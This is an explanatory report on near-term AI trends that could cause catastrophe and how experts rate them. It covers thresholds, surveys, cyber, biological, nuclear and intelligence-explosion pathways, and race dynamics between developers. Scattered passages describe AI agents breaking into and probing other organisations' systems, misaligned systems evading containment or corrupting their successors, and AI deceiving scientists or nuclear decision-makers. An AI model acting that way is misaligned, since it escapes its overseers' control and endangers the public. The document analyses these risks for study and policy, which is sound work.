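# Near-term AI development trends that could cause catastrophe, and how experts rank them

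## What counts as catastrophic, and which trends are in question

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text, program computers and answer questions on almost any subject have come into wide use since the early 2020s. They help in medicine, science and education, but they also do harm, mostly of familiar kinds such as fraud, leaks of private data and discrimination. Some researchers argue that changes already under way in AI could lead, within about ten years, to a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic or a war, and some think humanity might not recover from it.

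AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so governments have to decide how to respond before the evidence is conclusive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

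Global catastrophic risk has no single precise definition, as the review *Extinction of the human species* points out, and studies of AI use at least four very different thresholds for catastrophe.

### Four thresholds

The lowest threshold for a catastrophe is 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, used in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, so the threshold for deaths is low, but the threshold for damage is not.

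*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to institutions, such as a global collapse of democracy. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The three thresholds differ considerably in severity. A loss of $100 billion is about five times what the FBI reported for cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already cost more than that every year. They also concede that a worldwide authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

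Raising the threshold for "catastrophic" left a gap between it and the level below, "severe", which stops at $10 billion. A loss of $50 billion, for example, fits neither level. *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson's slides on the same study, closes the gap by extending "severe" to $100 billion.

A much higher threshold requires that more than 10% of humanity die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute uses this threshold too, for what it calls a global catastrophe. At today's population, that is roughly 800 million deaths, about 800 times the figure in the Delphi study.

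The highest threshold is extinction, although survey questions often stretch it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording is close to existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tries out the simpler definition, on which only extinction counts, and finds at least two things wrong with it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints:

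- every human being is dead;
- civilisation has collapsed and people can never restore a viable one;
- people have lost their influence over the future for good, perhaps while living on in comfort.

Permanent disempowerment need not kill anyone. It could therefore count as existential without ever reaching the 10% line.

Whether an event counts as a catastrophe can depend on the threshold chosen. Suppose someone alters an influenza virus with the help of an AI system, and the outbreak kills three million people in two years. That would be a catastrophe by the 50-death and one-million-death thresholds, but it would fall far short of the 10% threshold, since three million people are about 0.04% of humanity.

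Natural events of this size are fairly common. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, counted four pandemics in the last hundred years above a threshold of about one million deaths, scaled to population: COVID, HIV/AIDS, the Hong Kong flu and the influenza of 1957–58. Even the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people out of fewer than two billion, killed well under 10% of the world's population. Yet Grey and Segerie (2025), who also set their threshold at about 10% of the global population, cite it in *The AI Risk Spectrum* as a historical example of a catastrophe. This seems to be because they count everyone affected, whether or not they die.

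A probability of "AI catastrophe" therefore means little without a threshold and a date. The same person can consistently think that an event killing 50 people is likely by 2050 and that one killing 10% of humanity is very unlikely.

### Trend, pathway, outcome

People arguing about AI risk often fail to distinguish between trends, pathways and outcomes. A trend is a direction of change in AI capability, use or industry that is already under way. A pathway is the chain of steps by which the trend would lead to a catastrophe, and the outcome is the resulting harm. In the influenza case, the trend is that AI models' knowledge of biology grows every year, and the outcome is three million deaths. The pathway is that someone who wants to do harm obtains the virus, alters it successfully and releases it, and health services then fail to contain the spread. Evidence that models have become better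 at virology bears on only one or two of these steps.

Sienicki and Sienicki rightly insist on this point. For a sudden disaster, they sketch a chain in which a hazard has real effects, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, and a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows. The catastrophe becomes existential only if recovery also fails. Each step needs its own argument. Anyone who predicts extinction also has to explain why nobody would survive, even though people live all over the planet in very different circumstances.

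In gradual disempowerment, institutions hand important decisions to AI systems, and people lose influence until they have no realistic way to regain it. Delegating decisions does not count as disempowerment as long as people can still overrule or replace the system.

### Eight trends

Eight trends recur in arguments about near-term catastrophe.

1. Skill at cyberattack. AI systems are getting better at finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. Security analyses by AI companies indicate, as Bengio and colleagues report, that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations.

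2. Skill at biology. Models can give more help with the science that serves both medicine and weapons. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who want to make a biological weapon.

3. Automated AI research. Developers give their own systems a growing part of the work of building the next ones, such as writing code and running experiments. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that this will speed up progress dramatically before 2030, though they find a slowdown plausible too.

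4. Autonomous agents with wide access. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's files. In the year to early 2026, the programming tasks that agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of a human programmer's time to about half an hour. Businesses are also connecting agents to more of their accounts and systems.

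5. Military use. Armed forces are bringing AI into drones and into decisions about operations, and the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has AI in military decision-making as one of its five subjects, beside weapons of mass destruction. An expert whom Thompson quotes thought that AI-enhanced drones had already caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. So wide a range is little more than a guess.

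6. Competition between developers and between states. Companies and governments are trying to build and deploy powerful systems before their rivals do. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, while most of their measures to manage risk remain voluntary.

7. Concentration of power. Control of the most capable systems, with the income and influence that they bring, is gathering in few hands. Experts in the Delphi study pointed to economies of scale in computing and to the way commercial and political power feed each other.

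8. Dependence on AI for information and decisions. By early 2026 at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In some countries that was more than half the population, against probably less than a tenth in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. People and organisations are leaving more of what they read, and more of what they decide, to these systems.

These eight are a small part of what people worry about. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 existing frameworks and sorted into 24 categories. The total reflects how much people have written about AI risks and how finely they divide them. The database held about 770 entries in August 2024 and grew because the team added more frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). A risk's share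 of the entries doesn't show how dangerous it is, either. In an earlier edition of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), competition between developers or states made up 1% of the entries and exposure to toxic content made up 8%.

The experts in the Delphi study rated the 24 categories, which match the eight trends only loosely. Competition and concentration of power each have their own category. Cyberattack, biological weapons and autonomous weapons share one, so readers can't tell from a high rating which of them the experts had in mind. Automated AI research has no category of its own and is one item in the definition of "dangerous capabilities". Dependence is spread across several categories, including overreliance, loss of human agency and loss of consensus reality.

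### Four kinds of cause

Researchers also sort risks by who or what causes the harm. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately using AI. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that conflict with those of its designers or users. An accident is a failure or error that no person or AI system intended. Structural harm, which many writers call systemic, builds up from the choices of many people and firms, none of whom intended it.

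Authors draw the boundaries between risk categories differently. Bengio and colleagues use three groups and place both loss of control and ordinary unreliability under "malfunctions". Grey and Segerie treat accidents and competitive races as amplifiers, which make every other kind of risk more likely and more severe. In practice, such categories are useful for showing where someone could intervene.

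One trend can contribute to all four, as the influenza case shows. A terrorist might make the virus (misuse), or a legitimate laboratory might follow a faulty AI-written protocol and let a virus escape (accident). An AI agent with access to laboratory equipment might pursue a goal that its users never wanted (misalignment). Developers might also each drop a safety test to keep up with the others, until no model on the market has adequate safeguards. AI's skill at biology plays a part in all four cases, but a filter that refuses requests from terrorists would help only in the first. Saeri and colleagues likewise observe that dangerous capabilities in general can cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

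The literature is often vague about whether harm is intentional. When Slattery and colleagues coded the entries in their earlier edition by intent, 34% described intentional harm, 35% described unintentional harm, and 31% did not clearly specify which.

### Median and mean

Studies that ask many people for a probability have to reduce the answers to one number. The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people.

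If five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the median is 5% and the mean is 7.6%. If the most worried expert says 80% instead of 20%, the median is still 5%, but the mean rises to 19.6%. Probabilities cannot go below zero, so when most answers are low, an extreme answer can raise the mean much more than it can lower it.

When Grace and colleagues put their question about extinction or disempowerment to 1,321 AI researchers, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The answers ranged from 0% to 100% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

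The median gives a fair idea of what a typical respondent thinks, but it doesn't reflect how worried the more worried half is. If the expert at 10% in the example had answered 90% instead, the median would be the same. The mean would rise, but a few extreme answers can largely determine it. The Delphi study reports means and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, so their figures would differ somewhat even if both had used the same threshold.

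### Kinds of evidence

Measurements of AI capability over time show how fast a trend is moving, but they cannot by themselves show what people will do with the capability. Controlled experiments get closer to that. Researchers give some participants an AI system and others only a tool such as internet search, then compare how well the two groups do at a dangerous task or a harmless stand-in for it. The difference in performance is called uplift. Incident records show what has already gone wrong. They include no human extinction, but that absence proves little about the risk of one.

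Researchers rely on judgement to assess events without precedent. Surveys show what people who build or study AI believe, and how far they disagree. A Delphi study shows which beliefs specialists still hold after reading each other's reasons. Forecasting panels show what probability people put on a precisely worded event by a fixed date, and whether people with good forecasting records give different estimates from subject experts. In risk modelling, researchers break a pathway to harm into steps, assign a probability to each and combine them. The result shows how likely the harm is only if the chain is complete and the estimates for its steps are sound.

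## Arguments for sudden catastrophe from cyberattack, biology, automated research and war

Unlike the other trends, cyberattack, biology, automated AI research and war could cause harm faster than governments can respond. A cyberattack could do its damage in days, and runaway AI research might take a year or two. The four arguments also rely on each other. Scenarios in which AI systems escape human control often end with an engineered virus or a nuclear war, so doubts about the biology and war arguments apply to those scenarios too.

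### Cyberattack

Most large programs contain flaws that nobody has found yet, and finding one that an attacker can exploit has usually taken skill and time. The argument is that if AI systems can do this work cheaply, an attacker could collect many unknown flaws and set AI agents to break into thousands of organisations at once. Many of these rely on the same few suppliers of software and computing, so a single flaw can expose a large number of them. The attacker could then shut down electricity, payments and hospitals at the same time. Each would be harder to restore while the others were down, so the outage could last long enough to kill people.

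Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause billions of dollars in damage, according to the Associated Press report in CityNews, *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). That could mean attacks on power grids, water systems and banks. The report also cites experts who find the idea far-fetched because they think the internet is too divided for bots to overrun all of it.

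Most people agree that AI can make it easier to break into computer systems, but they disagree about whether many break-ins would make systems fail at the same time and stay down, since defenders can use the same AI. A software company, for example, can use it to find and fix flaws in its own code before anyone attacks. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that in largely digital fields, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other.

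However, a software fix does nothing until someone installs it. Chan and colleagues accept that human procedures could slow defenders even here. A hospital, for example, may have to take equipment out of use to update it, and may lack the staff to do so. Defenders also need access to the same AI systems as attackers in time to use them, which they would not have if a hostile state were ahead in AI.

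Suppose 5,000 hospitals use the same program and 90% of them install a security fix within a week. The other 500 are still open to attack, which is plenty for a criminal who wants ransom money but much less useful to someone who wants every hospital to fail at once. Slow fixes are therefore a good reason to expect more serious attacks, but a weaker reason to expect a catastrophe.

Damage of a few billion dollars would fall well short of the $100 billion threshold. A long blackout in a large country could pass it, and failing hospitals could cause more than 50 deaths in a day. Reaching a million deaths would probably take weeks without power or clean water across a large region, so the attacker would have to keep breaking systems as fast as engineers restored them. Even people who worry about such attacks usually don't expect them to cause extinction. *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*,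 a Wall Street Journal explainer published in the Hindustan Times, lists the collapse of power grids or financial systems among the catastrophes that fall short of extinction. Grey and Segerie, who count victims more broadly, class the crippling of a nation's financial system as catastrophic.

### Biology

In the biological pathway, AI advice leads to the design of a pathogen. The attacker then makes a working version, produces more of it and releases it, causing an outbreak that health services cannot contain. The attacker might be either a person using an AI system as an adviser or a misaligned AI system that gets people to do the physical work.

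Turning a design into a working pathogen is the hardest step to judge. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks people who worry about AI underestimate how hard this step is. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, he said that if a good design were enough, "drug design would be very easy." He compared the work to building with Lego without instructions, because the sequence, temperature and environment all have to be right, and one misplaced piece makes the structure collapse.

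Xing's second point is that chemical weapons are rare even though blueprints for them are openly available on the internet. He credits regulation, law enforcement and control of the supply chains for materials.

Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which writes AI forecasts and scenarios, gave the same reporters something like a reply to Xing, although he was not answering Xing directly. He said that many scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, and that he found it easy to imagine a much smarter and more strategic system tricking one of them into building and releasing a virus.

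Larsen's answer deals with part of the objection. A professional virologist already has the lab skills, equipment and permission to buy materials, so an AI system that deceived one would get around much of what stops a novice. But Xing's point about drug design also applies to professionals, who often fail despite good equipment and strong incentives. Larsen therefore has to assume that the AI system's designs are much better than anything people produce today, or that the virologist keeps trying for a long time without noticing what the work is for.

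What Chan and colleagues write about how AI systems learn gives Xing some support. Recent progress in mathematics and programming has relied on models making many attempts and getting quick feedback on each one. In biology, they point out, progress might depend more on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive. An AI system would then face the same trial and error as a human scientist. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, suggested to Scripps News that a self-improving system might create new life forms in an automated laboratory without human helpers. Such a system would not need to deceive anyone, but its experiments could still fail.

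None of this settles how much uplift present systems give a novice, which is a matter for controlled experiments.

The later steps favour the attacker more clearly. A large chemical attack needs a large quantity of the weapon because it harms only the people it reaches, whereas a virus copies itself. As Chan and colleagues note, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but someone still has to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to people one at a time. If models that can help with weapons arrive before good safeguards against misuse, there will be a dangerous period even if the safeguards come later.

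An attack that got this far could kill a million people and still be no worse than several natural pandemics of the last century. Killing 10% of humanity would take a pathogen considerably more destructive than the 1918 influenza. An attacker could reach that threshold only by combining high lethality with wide spread, which makes Xing's laboratory problem even harder.

### Automated AI research

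Chan and colleagues wrote the fullest recent version of the argument about automated research. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so the warning comes partly from people at the companies automating the research. They examine an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. They focus on software because an improved program can be used for further research almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years.

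AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. As they take over more of the research, they act like additional researchers and produce better AI systems, which further enlarge and speed up the research workforce. One estimate of how large that workforce could become starts from computing power. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on work that would take a human researcher a day. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading companies employ. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

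A larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. The authors weigh the two effects with a formula from the economics of innovation, in which ^ marks a power:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the model, E grows in proportion to A once AI does all the research, because better software means more or better automated researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). As the software improves, this rate rises if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

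The values come from a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill of three subfields of AI research, which gives averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. At these values, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

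This result depends heavily on r, which nobody knows very well. The central estimates for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of them the 90% credible interval extends below 1, where there is no explosion. If r were 1.1, with β unchanged, the same formula would give about five years instead of 17 months. The software would have to become about eight billion times better in that time, compared with a few hundred times in the authors' calculation. The authors accept that physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, and progress might well reach those limits before the software had improved that much.

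Computing power is a more basic difficulty. Researchers test ideas about AI by running experiments on chips, and millions of automated researchers would have to share the chips that exist. Chan and colleagues report limited evidence that software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They counter that researchers can already use very small models to predict how large ones will behave, and that more research could improve those predictions. They say the evidence does not yet show whether experiments would have to grow in this way. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which might also delay the loop.

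Chan and colleagues describe the further steps that could turn very fast progress into loss of control. As people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems. A misaligned system could then corrupt the development of its successors, or get around the measures that contain it, as OpenAI's agents did on a small scale when they broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. More capable systems might keep running on computers their operators don't control, in networks that are hard to shut down. At the extreme, Chan and colleagues think this could lead to humanity's marginalisation or extinction.

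The case for these later steps is much weaker. The authors can estimate a range for r, but they have no comparable figure for how likely a rapidly improving system is to be misaligned or how well it could resist correction. They also acknowledge that AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people more time, and that AI could speed up safety research.

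*AI 2027* is a scenario that Larsen wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and three others in 2025. As the Hindustan Times summarises it, superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than people, marginalise humanity and then exterminate it in the 2030s because people have become an inconvenience. A scenario can show how each step could follow from the one before, but not that the steps are probable, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely even if it makes it easier to picture. Kokotajlo's group says in the title of its November 2026 forecast update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, that the intelligence explosion will probably happen "in 2027 after all".

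Critics object to this form of argument. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim, and Xing called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". Soares replies that the details don't matter, because a system that improved itself would find methods humans can't imagine. He may be right that nobody can predict its methods. But if his conclusion doesn't depend on any particular method, evidence about laboratories, robots or missiles can never count against it, and readers can judge it only on the earlier steps of his argument.

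Faster research alone does not meet any threshold for catastrophe. A permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe, and *AI 2027* ends in extinction.

### War

In the usual account of how AI could cause nuclear war, armed forces add AI to the systems that warn of an attack and advise on a response, because they have to interpret a lot of data in very little time. The system then gives a false warning of an attack, or bad advice in a crisis. Leaders have only minutes to decide and no quick way to check, so they launch, and the other side retaliates.

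Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* also describes less direct ways AI could cause or worsen a war. Automated systems could undermine nuclear deterrence, or AI could speed up weapons development and make the future seem all-or-nothing, which would raise the stakes of a conflict between great powers. Chan and colleagues argue that if automated research seems about to turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one, its rivals have a reason to threaten it or strike first. This could happen even without an intelligence explosion, if a rival government believes one is coming.

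The most careful attempt to test the nuclear argument is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with a long history of work on nuclear strategy. As The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) recounts, the researchers considered three ways in which AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons:

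- A government deliberately puts AI into the chain of decisions.
- AI deceives the people who decide, either with messages that persuade them a strike is necessary or with false technical data and signals.
- An AI system gains unauthorised control, most likely through a computer network.

They concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command and control systems have strict safeguards, CityNews reports. They added that this could change if governments integrate AI into the decision chain or if AI gains unauthorised access.

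RAND's finding is a serious objection to the idea that an AI system could simply take over the missiles. Khlaaf makes the same objection on engineering grounds. She told Scripps News that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet and that their builders work to far stricter standards than ordinary software companies. She gave the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities and that someone had to bring in on a USB drive. But the worm did get in, and an AI system that could persuade someone to carry a drive would also get past the lack of an internet connection.

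Safeguards against intruders do little to stop a government from changing its own nuclear systems, and they cannot stop leaders from believing something false. How far nuclear states will let AI into warning and decision-making therefore matters most and is hardest to predict. Experts at a February 2026 roundtable saw considerable room for policy to reduce the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and also discussed how AI might reduce nuclear risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). An AI warning system that made fewer mistakes than human operators could prevent a false alarm from turning into a war, but a military in a hurry may adopt one before anyone knows whether it makes fewer mistakes.

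Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who sits on the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thinks the discussion emphasizes the wrong thing. He told Scripps News that AI amplifies the danger of nuclear war, but that the material risk still lies in the weapons. He sees AI as one more reason to worry about a danger that has existed for more than 80 years.

A few nuclear warheads on large cities could kill more than a million people. A war between the countries with the largest arsenals could plausibly kill more than 10% of humanity if it were followed by a nuclear winter, in which soot blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Of the four dangers, war would need the least new technology to reach that threshold, because the weapons already exist.

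### From mass death to extinction

Even if most of humanity died, a very large number of people would still be alive. An argument that a catastrophe would cause extinction therefore needs several more premises, which *Extinction of the human species* and RAND's work help to identify.

1. The cause of death reaches virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, including communities that isolate themselves.
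2. Any survivors are unable to support themselves or have children.
3. People do not understand the threat and find a response in time.
4. If the first wave leaves survivors, something goes on killing them after society has collapsed.

RAND researchers tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether AI could cause human extinction without considering whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The nuclear war scenario did not refute the hypothesis. Even if AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, there are too many people, spread too widely, for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

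A pathogen comes closer to causing extinction. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors out of 8.3 billion people, it would have to kill 99.99994%. The researchers thought a combination of pathogens could probably approach that, but AI would still have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves. They could not rule out extinction by this route or say whether it was likely.

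RAND's researchers found the clearest physical threat outside the four pathways. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could leave the Earth too hot to live on. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat", according to The Sociable, but were unsure what AI would contribute.

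In all three scenarios, an AI system would need the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and a way to keep running without human maintenance. Today's systems lack the last of these, because power stations and data centres would stop soon after the people who run them died. Vermeer still finds it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

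Extinction could also come in two stages, since a small population that survived one disaster would be much more vulnerable to the next. RAND's report says this risk could be high. Grey and Segerie, citing earlier work, consider an irrecoverable collapse possible but extremely unlikely.

Experts disagree most deeply about whether extinction would require intent. RAND concluded that extinction is not plausible in its three scenarios unless some actor is trying to cause it. Soares told Scripps News that it could happen as a side effect of escaped AI systems pursuing their goals. If more computers would help them and they had no reason to keep the planet habitable, they might transform it until people could no longer live there. They would need robots able to build factories, power stations and more robots. Optimists in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*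 argue that even the strongest AI would need people to build and control things in the physical world, which would make the most dangerous attempts easy to stop. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* makes a similar argument based on physical limits, and adds that researchers would have several natural checkpoints at which they could intervene.

Both objections assume that people can still intervene. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* instead considers an AI system that already has lasting control over humanity. Such a system could order some people to kill others, with or without advanced technology, and would not need to act quickly. On this view, RAND studied the wrong step, because loss of control would itself be the existential catastrophe, even if the deaths followed long afterwards or not at all.

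## Arguments for gradual catastrophe from competition, concentrated power and dependence

People could also lose control of AI without any person or machine taking it from them. Competition between developers, the concentration of power and growing dependence on AI could each lead to catastrophe through many small changes, none of which looks like a disaster at the time. Societies would have time to respond, and much of the disagreement is about whether they would.

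### How smaller harms could add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Under the decisive hypothesis, existential risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources for a goal of its own. Under the accumulative hypothesis, it comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which people cannot recover. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

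Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake recordings have made public debate almost impossible. Surveillance is everywhere, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable financial markets crash. People don't trust the authorities who are trying to restore order, each government is busy with its own crisis, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

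In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the trigger is much the same blackout that worries people who expect a sudden catastrophe, but the outcome depends mostly on the state of society before the attack. A healthier society might suffer terribly from the same blackout, but only for a few weeks.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm spreads fast, but not that a collapse would be permanent, since economies recovered. She also responds to critics who find the model too complicated to be useful. She suggests that regulators could watch for warning signs in each sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks across the banking system. They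 would need to know how much damage is too much, but she leaves that question to later research.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the more modest claim that AI could be a risk factor, which is easier to defend. A risk factor, a term they take from the philosopher Toby Ord, makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one, even if it would not be such a catastrophe itself. The standard example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive, but the countries fighting might use nuclear weapons or develop something worse.

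An AI arms race can be a risk factor for nuclear war even if no AI system launches a weapon or malfunctions. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, and that the race sours relations between two nuclear states enough to raise it to 1.5%. The chance of war over ten years would then rise from about 9.6% to about 14%.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several such pathways from technology that already existed in 2022. Social media algorithms that spread false claims about vaccines make a pandemic harder to contain, whether or not AI helped create the virus. An arms race diverts money and attention from other dangers, some of which get little of either. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Ord's example of the Biological Weapons Convention, whose annual budget of $1.4 million was less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

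They deliberately say little about AI's benefits. Faster vaccine development, for instance, might reduce the danger from pandemics more than misinformation increases it. Their argument therefore gives good reason to think AI can raise existential risk indirectly, but it does not show that AI raises that risk on balance.

### Competition

Developers might neglect safety even if all of them would prefer not to. Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 billion. If both keep up their safety work, or both cut it, they get $50 billion each. If only one cuts it, that company releases its products sooner and takes $80 billion, leaving $20 billion for the other.

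Each company that cuts its safety work also adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a serious accident, which would cost both companies $100 billion each in lawsuits and lost business. Each decision to cut therefore costs each of them $20 billion on average. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

| | B keeps its safety work | B cuts its safety work |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its safety work** | A: 50, B: 50 | A: 0, B: 60 |
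| **A cuts its safety work** | A: 60, B: 0 | A: 10, B: 10 |

If B keeps its safety work, A gets 60 by cutting its own and 50 by keeping it. If B cuts, A gets 10 by cutting and nothing by keeping it. A does better by cutting in either case, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both cut and get 10 each, although they would get 50 each if both kept their safety work.

The result depends on who pays for accidents. Cutting brings a company $30 billion in extra sales and costs it $20 billion in expected losses. If an accident cost each company more than $150 billion, cutting would no longer pay and the dilemma would disappear. A disaster that killed a million people would do far more damage than that, but mostly to people outside the two companies. Unless the law makes the companies pay for that damage, they have little financial reason to consider it.

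Events in 2026 fit the table only partly. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The table predicts this, since a company that holds back alone loses its market and is still exposed to its rival's accidents.

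Over the summer, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI did hold back. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios (2026) in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic (2026) announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI again stopped training its latest models and planned to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

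The pauses came after the companies' own agents had broken into other organisations' systems or probed them. Such incidents can drive away a developer's customers and attract regulators, which brings the developer closer to the point where it no longer benefits from cutting safety work. The summer pauses lasted only weeks, though, and the September one is too recent to show how long OpenAI will accept the disadvantages of pausing. They are all weak evidence of what a company would do if holding back for a year meant losing its lead.

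Also in September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to deliberately slow the improvement of its best models. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours, according to Connor Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) for the Council on Foreign Relations. Martin thinks the companies see their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

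A company gives up little by agreeing in public, so the agreement is weak evidence of what the companies will do. Altman's statement that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's public offering is somewhat better evidence, because a delay could be expensive. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. Martin sees the market's reaction as a strong incentive to keep going, even for executives who sincerely want to slow down.

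Optimists can fairly object that the table leaves out some options. Real companies can talk to each other and sign agreements, and governments can make rules for all of them. If A and B could each check on the other and respond to any cuts, they would in effect be choosing between 50 each and 10 each. Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman has pledged to match it, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026).

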